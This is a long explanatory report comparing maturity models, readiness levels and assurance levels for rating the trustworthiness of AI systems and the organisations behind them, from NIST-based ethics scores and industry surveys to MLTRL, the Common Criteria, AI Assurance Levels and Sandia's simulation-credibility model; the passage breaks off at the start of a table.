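Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. The total determines the score.

| Total points | Score | Combinations, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Three lows |
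| 4–5 | 2 | One medium and two lows; two mediums and a low; or one high and two lows |
| 6–7 | 3 | Three mediums; one of each; two mediums and a high; or two highs and a low |
| 8 | 4 | Two highs and a medium |
| 9 | 5 | Three highs |

Suppose the company with the hiring system wants a score for the statement "We measure our potential negative impacts". The evaluator finds test reports on accuracy, fairness, privacy and security, but none on explainability, environmental impact or copyright problems in the model the company bought, so coverage is medium (2). A company-wide policy requires these tests twice a year and after any major change. Two trained employees run them with a proper budget, and the results go to the executives and the heads of the main departments, so robustness is high (3). However, the data scientists chose all the metrics themselves and never spoke to recruiters or applicants,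 so input diversity is low (1). The total is 6, which gives a score of 3.

If the company then consulted its recruiters, input diversity might rise to medium and the total to 7, but the score would still be 3. To reach 4, it would also have to consult applicants and outside groups, or improve its coverage. The middle score is very broad, since 13 of the 27 possible combinations of judgements produce a 3. A company that does excellent work without outside input could get the same score as one that is mediocre at everything.

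The evaluator's notes are therefore more useful than the score. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to give evidence and reasons for each score, and to distinguish between finding no evidence of a practice and finding evidence that the company doesn't follow it. They expect scores to vary a lot between evaluators under the current guidelines.

They also scored this statement for two real companies, using one public document from each. OpenAI's 2023 document on its approach to safety, about 1,200 words long, mentioned only performance and privacy among the risk areas that NIST lists. It gave little detail on how the company measured them and referred to user feedback only in passing. OpenAI rated low on all three metrics and scored 1. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app and an English test, had published 18 pages of standards for the test. The standards covered most of the risk areas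 (high) and described the work in some detail without showing that staff do it (medium). They included no process for consulting test takers or universities (low), so Duolingo scored 3.

The scores compare two documents, so they don't show that Duolingo's test was more trustworthy than OpenAI's models. Later that year, OpenAI published a 27-page document with far more detail, though only on catastrophic risks.

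### Two ways to average the scores

Evaluators can average the statements' scores by NIST function or by quality. Averaging by function gives one number each for Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company might get 4.2 for Govern but less than 2 for the other three, which suggests it has written policies that few people carry out. Dotan and colleagues see this pattern as a possible sign of ethics washing. Another company might do well on Govern and Manage but badly on Map and Measure. It is acting on risks it has not properly studied, so it may be dealing with the wrong ones.

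Averaging by quality gives separate scores for fairness, privacy and other qualities, which helps to catch companies that advertise their work on one or two risks and ignore the rest. These averages are possible only if evaluators have scored the individual statements, and some are based on very few statements. Only two mention fairness by name. One is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias, and the other is that it ensures the system meets the company's own standards on bias. A company that scored 5 on the first and 1 on the second would average 3 for fairness, even though it documents bias thoroughly and does almost nothing about it.

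### What the rating says about one system

A high score is a reason to expect that somebody in the company has tested its AI systems, written down the results and taken responsibility for the risks. A recruiter can't use it to judge whether today's ranking of applicants is any good. A company can do well on evaluating bias however large the gap it finds, as with NIST's subcategory on fairness.

Dotan and colleagues chose to rate the process because fairness depends heavily on context and they wanted to let organisations decide for themselves what it means. A few statements come closer to rating results. For instance, the company should demonstrate before release that the system is valid and reliable and "meets our standards". But the company sets those standards, and an outsider who sees only the score does not know what they are.

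A single score for the whole organisation is even less informative, because it can hide differences between systems. A bank might test its lending model every week and never test the chatbot on its website. Scoring each system separately solves this problem, but the evaluator is still rating how people manage the system rather than the system itself.

A low score does not show that a system is bad either, just as organisations at level 1 of the Capability Maturity Model often produced software that worked. The score is most useful for helping a buyer decide what to ask for. If a vendor claims a high level, test reports should exist, and the buyer can ask to see them. For some qualities, buyers have few good alternatives to the score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

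### One path to maturity or several

Technology and consulting companies created most of the earlier maturity models for AI ethics. Dotan and colleagues object that these models assume one route to good practice, usually the one that suits a large corporation. For example, support from senior management comes at the last stage in Microsoft's model, but in a small firm it often comes first because the founder is the person who cares about responsible AI.

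Models from Salesforce and the Open Data Institute start with written policies and move on to practice. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it was already taking steps on AI ethics without a formal policy, and worried that a rating would overlook those steps. Another type of model starts with individual teams and later extends their methods to the whole company. This may suit a firm that gives its teams a lot of freedom, but not a centralised corporation.

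Each model also has its own vocabulary. Microsoft has five stages, from Latent to Leading, while the consultancy Ethical Intelligence has three (Below, Average and Exemplary). A company that reaches "Realizing" on one scale can't easily compare itself with a company rated on another, or tell whether it meets a regulator's expectations. Dotan and colleagues add that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they define good AI governance, because they also lobby governments on how to regulate AI.

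The criticism is largely fair. Averaging by function lets a company start anywhere, so a small firm can build up its measuring and managing before its policies, and a large one can do the reverse. But the start-up's worry remains, because the robustness metric rewards well-defined, company-wide policies, and an informal firm would still lose marks for not writing things down. Companies can improve in different orders, but the model leads them all towards roughly the same kind of organisation.

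MITRE's model is closer to a traditional ladder. Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues (2023), in *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide*, divide AI maturity into six pillars:

- ethical, equitable and responsible use
- strategy and resources
- organisation
- technology enablers
- data
- performance and application

The pillars contain 20 dimensions, and the organisation answers one multiple-choice question on each. Each answer places the organisation at one of five levels: Initial, Engaged, Defined, Managed or Optimized. Four of these names closely follow those in the software model of the 1990s. The guide lists sample evidence for each level, and an organisation should meet the criteria for one level before it claims the next.

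Bloedorn and colleagues let each organisation set a target that fits its mission, and accept that reaching level 5, the highest, on every dimension may be impractical or irrelevant. The model mainly measures how well an organisation adopts AI. It covers trustworthiness mostly in the first pillar and in dimensions such as "Robust and Reliable" and "User Trust". An organisation could therefore raise its overall result by hiring more AI staff or improving its computing platforms, without making any of its systems more trustworthy.

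### A pilot in five Portuguese organisations

Ferreira, Grilo and Maia (2025), in *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, tried their maturity model in three companies and two research centres in Portugal. They wanted something quicker than the EU's self-assessment list, which by their count has 133 questions. Their model has 57 statements on the seven EU requirements, which are divided into 20 sub-requirements. They added one of these sub-requirements themselves, on respect for copyright and other intellectual property.

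Nineteen people filled in the questionnaire between June and November 2023, choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most took 30 to 40 minutes, and the fastest took 8. The researchers converted the answers into four levels (Unaware, Exploratory or reactive, Proactive, and Strategic) without telling the respondents the formula beforehand. They then discussed the results with each group in person.

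The organisations were rated Exploratory on 44% of the requirements and Proactive on 33%. Companies whose business depended more on AI tended to get higher ratings. A machine-translation company was the only one to reach the top level, which it did on 7 of the 20 sub-requirements. A large IT company that was just starting its first AI projects was rated Unaware on 10 of the sub-requirements. This is only weak evidence of a pattern, because there were so few organisations and all were chosen for convenience.

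The disagreements between colleagues are more revealing because they show that the ratings depended partly on who answered, even though the AI systems were the same. At the translation company, the director of legal affairs strongly disagreed with several statements that most colleagues accepted, because the director counted a practice only if it was in writing and under formal control. Another employee, who was new, skipped 35 of the 57 statements. In at least two of the organisations, the most senior people gave more optimistic answers than the others.

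The pilot also shows how an organisation can avoid awkward questions by treating them as irrelevant. Ferreira and colleagues removed one statement, as not fully applicable, from the calculation for a research centre that develops facial-recognition tools. The statement was about assessing a system's effects on society beyond its users. At the group meeting, the centre's researchers discussed the section on society and democracy and concluded that their technology benefits both. Impact on society was among the five organisations' highest-rated requirements. Facial recognition often affects people who never chose to use it, so an outside assessor would probably have kept the statement.

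Even so, 17 of the 19 respondents found the report on their organisation very clear, and all five organisations intended to act on some of its recommendations. The model seems to have worked well for starting a conversation, which needs less precision than comparing companies.

### Where organisations stand

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, is the largest published effort to rate organisations on one scale. It surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in 19 industries and about 20 countries in February and March 2024. The organisations had to build, sell or use AI and have annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more, and the respondents had to know something about their company's decisions on responsible AI.

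Each organisation received two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational maturity score covers processes and leadership, such as staff training, support from the chief executive and a framework for managing risk. The operational maturity score covers specific measures applied to AI systems, such as testing performance across demographic groups. Both scores use the same five levels.

| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
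|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0–12.5 | Little awareness and no plans or processes | No mitigation of the risks identified |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | Aware of the need and considering options | Few or no formal measures |
| 3. Determined | 37.5–62.5 | Basic governance in place | A few measures fully in place, most of them ad hoc or at an early stage |
| 4. Managed | 62.5–87.5 | Comprehensive measures, with active adoption across the company | A wide range of measures fully in place |
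| 5. Optimized | 87.5–100 | Established and planning for the future | Comprehensive measures, with continuous monitoring and adaptation |

Most organisations were at the Managed level for organisational maturity, and 9% were Optimized. The average score for operational maturity was only about 35, with 7% of organisations scoring zero and 0.8% Optimized. No organisation reached the top level on both scales. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan for responsible AI better than they carry it out, and warn that outsiders may feel safer than they should.

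That is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. On the organisational questions, a company could earn 50 or even 75 points for a process it was still rolling out. On the operational questions, a measure earned 100 points if the company required it for all relevant systems and zero otherwise. A company halfway through introducing everything would therefore look fairly mature on the organisational scale but very immature on the operational one.

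The operational score also depends on which risks a company notices. Reuel and colleagues asked only about measures for risks that the respondent had called relevant, and just 29% named discrimination and fairness. A company that had never thought about bias could skip those questions without lowering its score. Companies that named more risks tended to score slightly lower, by about 0.65 points for each additional risk. Reuel and colleagues suggest that managing many risks at once is harder, which may also contribute.

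All the answers are self-reported, and respondents to such surveys tend to present their organisations favourably. The survey relied on senior executives, and in the Portuguese pilot senior people were often the more optimistic ones. 88% of the organisations also thought the developers of the underlying models, not the companies using them, should deal with the risks of generative AI. If a company with this view buys its AI from a supplier, its own maturity may be a very poor guide to the system its staff use.

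Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* regrouped the same 1,000 companies into four stages: setting principles, establishing a programme, putting it into practice, and becoming a "pioneer" that anticipates new risks. Its overall rating also includes a separate score for generative AI. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) added results from a second survey of 1,500 companies.

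| Rating | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational, 2024 | 3% | 25% | 63% | 9% |
| Operational, 2024 | 53% | 40% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Overall, 2024 | 8% | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Overall, 2025 | 14% | 67% | 19% | Under 1% |

The two surveys are weak evidence of change in either direction. The World Economic Forum points to the rise in the share of companies at stage 3, from 14% to 19%, but the share at stage 1 rose by more, and the average stage was just above 2 in both years. The second survey also covered more companies.

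For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and found an average maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 a year earlier. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a company at level 2 is integrating its basic practices into the organisation, and a company at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place. Only about 30% of organisations had reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents. Organisations that had made somebody clearly responsible for the work averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that had not.

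McKinsey added controls on agents as a new dimension in 2026, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. If it weighted the dimensions equally, adding a weak one would have lowered the average, and the older dimensions may have improved more than the average did. On both the Accenture and the McKinsey scales, the average company is slightly above level 2, which means it has a programme for responsible AI and is still working out how to apply it.

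Other methods give very different results. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders, and 61% placed their organisations in its two most advanced groups, where responsible AI is part of core operations and decisions. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* summarises a study of public disclosures by 2,972 companies, which found that only 13% align their AI strategy with a formal framework. Executives probably overstate what their companies do, while public documents leave out some of the work, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

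## Readiness levels and assurance levels

A buyer may care more about a product than about the company behind it. Readiness levels and assurance levels each rate a product on a single scale, but a product can rate high on readiness and low on assurance. For example, a chatbot with a million users has a long record of operation even if no outsider has examined it.

### The nine technology readiness levels

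NASA's scale is now common far from space flight. *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, which assesses the maturity of software for health and social care, lists the nine levels in NASA's wording. In plainer terms:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. They have formulated a concept or an application.
3. They have shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work.
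4. Engineers have validated components in a laboratory.
5. They have validated components in a relevant environment.
6. They have demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment.
7. They have demonstrated a prototype in space.
8. They have completed the actual system and qualified it for flight through tests.
9. The system has worked on a successful mission.

Many of the steps depend on where the test took place. This makes sense for a fuel cell, because engineers can measure the conditions that matter, such as temperature and pressure, and reproduce them on the ground. An AI system's environment, however, includes all the data that will reach it, and nobody can list every way those data might change.

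*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera network that NASA set up in 2010 to watch for meteors. A machine-learning model took over telling meteors from planes, birds and clouds, and the network then spread around the world. At stations in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects caused false detections. Success at one station was therefore weak evidence that the same software would work at another.

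Browne and Bailey point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context. A target-recognition system may do very well in clear weather and fail in fog, so a single field demonstration could easily miss the problem. Technology readiness levels also do not explicitly account for training data quality or whether operators understand the system. They are still useful for screening out products that exist only as a research paper or a laboratory demonstration.

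The same number can also mean different things, because each field adapts the scale to its own work. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* puts a model at level 4 if its developers tested it on existing patient records with internal validation only. In *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, level 4 means validation in a laboratory or simulation, and a model tested on clinical data is at level 5. If a hospital compared a 4 from the first review with a 5 from the second, the difference might come only from the definitions.

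### A version for machine learning

Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to software that learns from data. Their Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) run from 0, where researchers have only ideas and mathematics, to 9, where the system is in use. A project moves up by passing a "gated review", in which a panel checks it against the requirements for its current level.

The review panel grows as the project develops. At level 0, the head of the research team can review the work alone. Other researchers join at level 1 and engineers at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. The code standards also rise. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues accept "hacky" code and discourage full testing, because most early ideas will change or fail. By level 6, the code has to be good enough for customers.

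The data requirements are the most important difference from NASA's scale. Sample or synthetic data are enough at level 1, but by level 4 the team needs real data that represent the intended use. At level 6, the team tests the model on data from different sources and on inputs altered to confuse it. At level 8, the team can run the system in "shadow mode", where it processes live data but nobody acts on the results. Deployment at level 9 requires continuous monitoring for drift, meaning changes in the data or in the relationships the model learned.

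A TRL Card records a project's level, test results, data sources and known limits. Lavin and colleagues include the card for a level 4 system that helps specialists examine images of brain tissue. The system classified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy. According to the card, images in use must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a human expert must take part, and nobody has yet validated the system for other diseases. A hospital with a different scanner would learn much more from these limits than from the system's level.

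A team can also deliberately return part of a project to a lower level, which is called a "switchback", and that part must then pass the reviews again. Any change to a component already in use sends it back to level 7 or earlier. One system for finding defects in manufactured metal went from level 9 to level 4, partly because differences between the sites where it was used had upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects.

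Switchbacks fit AI well, but they depend on someone noticing that the system has got worse. Lavin and colleagues therefore ask the owners of a deployed system to review it regularly. They also rate a system with several parts at the level of its least mature part, so a proven camera doesn't raise the level of a system whose model is untested.

The evidence that MLTRL improves AI systems is thin. Lavin and colleagues describe several projects, including the meteor cameras, and often write that a problem would have gone unnoticed without the framework, but they devised the framework and did not compare these projects with similar ones that used another method. An outside buyer would also struggle to verify a system's level, since much of the evidence for it is in the developer's internal documents.

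### Five conditions for military AI

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, took a different approach for national security. Their AI Readiness Level (AIRL) makes progress depend on five criteria as well as on demonstrations of the technology. Browne and Bailey later explained each one:

- Alignment: the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement. A munition that attacks targets in a no-strike zone would fail.
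- Justified confidence: test results from a wide range of conditions, including attempts to break the system, support relying on it.
- Governance: somebody is accountable for the system, monitors it in use and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of the mission. A drone's vision system trained only on summer images would rate low for winter.
- Human readiness: operators have trained with the system and know its limits, and a plan exists for human oversight.

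These criteria act as gates, so a high score on one does not make up for a failure on another. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that, in case studies by Browne and colleagues, commercially mature systems at technology readiness level 9 can fall as low as AIRL 1. Those systems were hypothetical, so the results illustrate how strict the rules are but do not show how any real product would score.

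If a rating includes human readiness, the same drone could pass with a trained crew and fail with an untrained one. This is reasonable when deciding whether to send that crew on a mission, because people who misunderstand a system may rely on it too much or too little. But the rating then applies to the drone and its crew together, so another unit that buys the same drone can't assume the rating holds for its own crew.

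The gates also leave room for judgement. Browne and Bailey give no general pass marks, and they accept that deciding when a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but unacceptable in one that controls a weapon. In an urgent case, commanders could deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion, as long as they know about the shortfall and plan for it. Governance can also turn into box-ticking. Browne and Bailey think an independent team should do the assessment because developers tend to be optimistic.

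### The Unified AI Readiness Level and RAIL

Vasquez and colleagues at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional use the name AIRL for another scale, the Unified AI Readiness Level. It combines MLTRL with a European Commission version of the NASA scale and a third model that covers data and algorithms. They wanted a reader or a language model to be able to assign a level from a written description alone. The scale starts with an "evidence ladder", which sets the level mainly by where the system has worked.

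| Unified AIRL | Evidence required | Corresponding MLTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, but no experiments | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks, with defined metrics | 2 |
| 4 | Components that work together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data | 4 |
| 6 | Demonstration as part of a larger workflow | 5 |
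| 7 | A prototype in real operation, such as a pilot | 6–7 |
| 8 | A complete system, verified and qualified or certified | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

A project can have impressive results even if its developers have no right to use the data behind them. Vasquez and colleagues therefore check six things: the definition of the use case, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. An explicit gap in any of these caps the level at 6 or 4, depending on how serious the gap is. In a regulated field such as medicine, a system without stated certification can't go above 7. The final level is the project's place on the ladder or the lowest cap that applies, whichever is lower.

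Several other rules keep levels down. Assessors ignore plans, and if two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, they pick the lower one. A new project does not inherit the level of a ready-made component it uses. Claims of a broad ability need evidence for the full range, since a technology is usually readier for narrow tasks than for general ones.

The RAIL classifier applies these rules with a panel of language models. One model reads the description and places the work on the ladder. Six others each check for one possible gap and must quote a passage to justify any cap on the level. An ordinary computer program then calculates the level. Finally, a "chief expert", also a language model, reviews the result and may lower the level but not raise it. Vasquez and colleagues divided the work this way because a single model tended to invent gaps or let a strong result outweigh a weakness stated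 in the text.

They tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from their institute. For comparison, they also gave a single model the rules of three scales. The language model Qwen3 32B did all the rating.

| Scale | Rated by | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original technology readiness levels | One model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| European Commission version | One model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AIRL | One model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
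| Unified AIRL | RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the European Commission version, the single model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which means a prototype in real operation. These ratings are probably too high, because student projects usually end well before that stage. One of the six theses reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real camera. The model's output included the caveat that a test on one object left doubts about other objects, but the rating was still level 7.

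Using a panel instead of a single model made much less difference than the choice of scale. On the Unified AIRL, the panel gave eight theses the same level as the single model did, and gave two others a 4 instead of a 5. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes in images, the panel's data-quality model found a sentence that the single model had missed, stating that the real validation set had unbalanced classes, and capped the level at 4.

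If the student had left that sentence out, the thesis would probably have kept its 5, because RAIL caps a rating only if the text states a gap. This rule is fair to a student whose summary doesn't mention data quality. It would be much riskier with a vendor's description of its own product, since the vendor could improve the rating by not disclosing gaps.

Another thesis exposed a weakness in the ladder placement. Its author had put an image-analysis model on a public web service. RAIL's evidence model classified this as a working prototype and proposed level 7, although Vasquez and colleagues note that a public web service is not the same as a pilot with real users. A cap lowered the level to 4. Without an admitted gap, the thesis might well have stayed at 7, because the chief expert did not lower a level in any of the cases Vasquez and colleagues examined.

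The test can't show whether RAIL is accurate, because no experts rated the theses. All ten came from one institute, and none came near the top of the scale. Vasquez and colleagues report that an earlier assistant, built by Betancourt and colleagues to estimate ordinary technology readiness levels, was compared with experts. It matched them exactly on four of eight prototypes and was within one level on three more. RAIL takes about 131 seconds per thesis, which is six times as long as a single model but still short enough that it would be worth comparing RAIL with human raters before anyone used it to award funding.

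### The Common Criteria

A buyer who wants to know who checked a product needs an assurance level, because readiness levels do not usually depend on who did the checking. The best-known assurance levels come from computer security. Government bodies in twelve countries publish the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. It has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs).

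| Level | Short name | What the evaluation adds | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses | None specified |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on development | Basic |
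| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and the implementation itself | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a clearer structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal analysis and confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

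An evaluator can complete EAL1 without help from the developer. From EAL2 upward, the developer has to provide increasing amounts of information. EAL4 is the highest level likely to make economic sense for an existing product, because EAL5 and above usually require the developer to design for the evaluation from the start. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture, put the cost of EAL2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and of EAL4 at $300,000 to $750,000.

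The levels grade how rigorously a product was checked. According to the same lecture, certification means that the evaluation was careful and in good faith, not that the product is suitable or secure. One reason is that each evaluation covers the security functions listed in a document called the security target. A product with a short list could reach EAL4 and one with a long list only EAL2, yet the second might protect a particular customer better.

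As the last column of the table shows, a higher level does imply some strength. A product can't reach EAL6 if evaluators find that a skilled attacker could break the functions under evaluation. But this doesn't cover anything the security target leaves out.

ISO (2026) published a new edition of this part of the standard in April, and it keeps EAL1 to EAL7 (iTeh Standards, 2026). The top levels would be hard to apply to a large neural network. EAL7 currently works only for products with a narrow security function that evaluators can analyse mathematically. Browne and Bailey note that tracing how an input leads to an output in a complex network can be practically impossible. Evaluators could more easily examine the ordinary software around the model, such as its login controls.

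### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. At higher levels, auditors get more time and access, and can rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
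| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Parts of the systems' inner workings, test logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
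| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company reports that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. At AAL-1, the auditors would run their own tests for a few weeks, but would mostly accept the company's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, they would also repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model in use is the one they examined. At AAL-3, they would follow major training runs as they happened, which would make it hard for the company to hide a more dangerous model. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditors must assume that the company, or a government, is actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

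They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They acknowledge that some professions would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get more work if audits were more widely used. Another author, Miles Brundage, works at the think tank AVERI, and told Fortune (2026) that it was not trying to sign up large companies as customers.

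A harder problem for readers is that audits become both broader and deeper as the level rises. Auditors examine one system at AAL-1 but the whole company, in more depth, at AAL-3. The broader scope makes sense because a company could have a well-behaved public chatbot and a much riskier model in internal use. But a hospital that wants to know about the chatbot would have to read the report to find out how much of the extra work concerned the chatbot. The Common Criteria avoid this problem because all seven of their levels can apply to the same product.

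Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days, for example when a company gives its chatbot a new tool or relaxes a filter without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition changes. A level is therefore of little use without a date and a list of conditions.

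### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property that matters for a particular use. It does not assign the system a level. If the property is safety, people usually call it a safety case.

For the chatbot that answers questions on nuclear science, the main claim might be that analysts can use it to look up facts about reactors. The developer would break this down into smaller claims:

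- The chatbot answers such questions correctly at least 90% of the time.
- Analysts check any answer that could support an accusation.
- The version in use is the one that the developer tested.

The developer would then give evidence for each claim, such as test results, a trial with analysts and a record of software updates. A reader might object that the test questions came from textbooks, while analysts ask about inspection reports. The developer would learn from this objection which test to run next. A readiness level of 7 would not reveal the problem, because it would only show that somebody had tried a prototype in a real setting.

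The main drawback of assurance cases is that they take time and expertise to read, so a buyer can't compare ten of them as quickly as ten numbers. The developer often writes the case and chooses the evidence, so a weak argument may look convincing to someone who doesn't know what has been left out. On balance, levels are better for narrowing down a long list of candidates, and an assurance case for deciding whether to rely on one system for an important job.

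The two can also be used together. Browne and Bailey suggest that the US Department of Defense could require an "AI safety case" report before it deploys any system with an AI component. Under the scheme from Brundage and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 would verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 they would directly verify everything material. If a case depended heavily on one test, a reader could then ask whether the auditors had repeated it.

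## Rating how well one system is understood for one task

Readiness levels and assurance levels don't measure how well anyone understands a system's performance on a user's own task, which the user often needs to know. A chatbot can have a million users and a thorough security audit without ever having been tested on nuclear science. Engineers at Sandia had a similar problem with computer simulations, and the TCMM has a lot in common with the scale they published in 2007.

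### A scale for computer simulations

Engineers use simulations to predict how a nuclear power plant, a waste store or a weapon will behave, sometimes in conditions they cannot test. The simulations solve equations for quantities such as heat and stress throughout the object. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) wanted a way to judge how much work had gone into supporting such a prediction. They had tried technology readiness levels and the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, but found the results hard to interpret because it was unclear what a level meant or how to use it.

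They also rejected two assumptions they had heard from colleagues: that the simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, and that a simulation is trustworthy if an excellent scientist produced it. In their view, a large project also depends on less glamorous work, such as testing the software and estimating errors.

Their Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) rates six elements of a simulation project, each from level 0 to level 3.

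| Element | What the assessor examines | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How closely the simulated object matches the real one | Little or no detail | Full detail, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Whether the equations come from physics or from fitting curves to data | Unknown or purely empirical equations | Physics-based equations throughout, with minimal adjustment to fit data |
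| Code verification | Errors in the software | Minimal testing | Rigorous tests of every important algorithm |
| Solution verification | Errors from approximate calculation and human mistakes | Large errors, or errors of unknown size | Small errors on all important results, and independent repeats of important runs |
| Model validation | Comparisons with experiments | Few or none | Comparisons for all important results, in conditions directly relevant to the application |
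| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | What the engineers do not know, and how much it affects the results | No analysis | Comprehensive analysis, with no significant assumptions |

At level 0, the engineers rely on their own judgement and experience. At level 1 they have done some informal checks, and at level 2 some formal checks with some peer review. Level 3 requires independent peer review of every element. To reach any level, a project must also meet the criteria for the levels below it. Oberkampf and colleagues want people with detailed knowledge of an element to rate it, and to rate the work as it stands, not as it might look by the next programme review.

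If a project meets only half the criteria for level 2, the assessor can give it 1.5. A weak element can also limit the rating of another. A good match between a simulation and an experiment is weaker evidence for the model if the software may contain bugs, because a bug could happen to cancel out an error in the physics. Model validation and uncertainty quantification can therefore be rated at most two levels above the lower-rated of the two verification elements. Suppose a team's comparisons with experiments merit level 3, but it has never estimated its numerical errors and so gets level 0 for solution verification. Its rating for model validation falls to 2.

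The PCMM rates the maturity of the modelling work, not the accuracy of the predictions. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of a component with welded joints. The team ignores differences in weld strength and gets level 0 for uncertainty quantification. It then runs several simulations with different weld strengths, finds that they affect the result a lot, and moves up to level 1. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but a manager who has to approve the component now knows about an uncertainty that nobody had previously measured.

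Accuracy usually improves as PCMM scores rise, but a higher score does not guarantee higher accuracy. Users of the PCMM commonly mistook a rising score for proof that accuracy was rising too.

Oberkampf and colleagues also kept requirements out of the rating. Several earlier scales for simulations had graded whether the results were accurate enough for their intended use. Such a grade is convenient for busy managers, but the same work could get a different level if the requirement changed. With the PCMM, the team rates the work first and then compares it with the project's requirements. Even if the simulation meets them all, the product may still be bad, since the simulation could be correctly predicting that a component will break.

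The separation is not complete, because to reach level 3 for solution verification the team must show that its numerical errors are small, which is a requirement about accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues defend this exception by arguing that if those errors were large, nobody could tell whether a comparison with an experiment was testing the physics or the arithmetic.

Sandia revised the scale twice, but assessments still differed significantly in approach and rigour, and appeared to have little impact. Partly for these reasons, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues revised it again in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (2013). Their version has nine elements, including one for how completely the customer has specified what the simulation is for. They call it an "expert elicitation tool", meaning a structured way of getting specialists to report what they know.

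### From simulations to AI

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) credits the PCMM with showing a simulation's strengths and weaknesses quickly, but objects that it applies mainly to three-dimensional models. A chatbot has no geometry, and no set of equations gives the right answer to a question about reactors. Some of the PCMM's other ideas transfer easily, so an assessor can still choose one application, rate several qualities on four levels, and judge the quality of the evidence before that of the results.

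Steinmetz's 2024 poster, *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, presented an early version of the TCMM with seven dimensions. Steinmetz and colleagues reduced these to five in their later paper.

| Dimension in 2024 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Dimension in the later paper |
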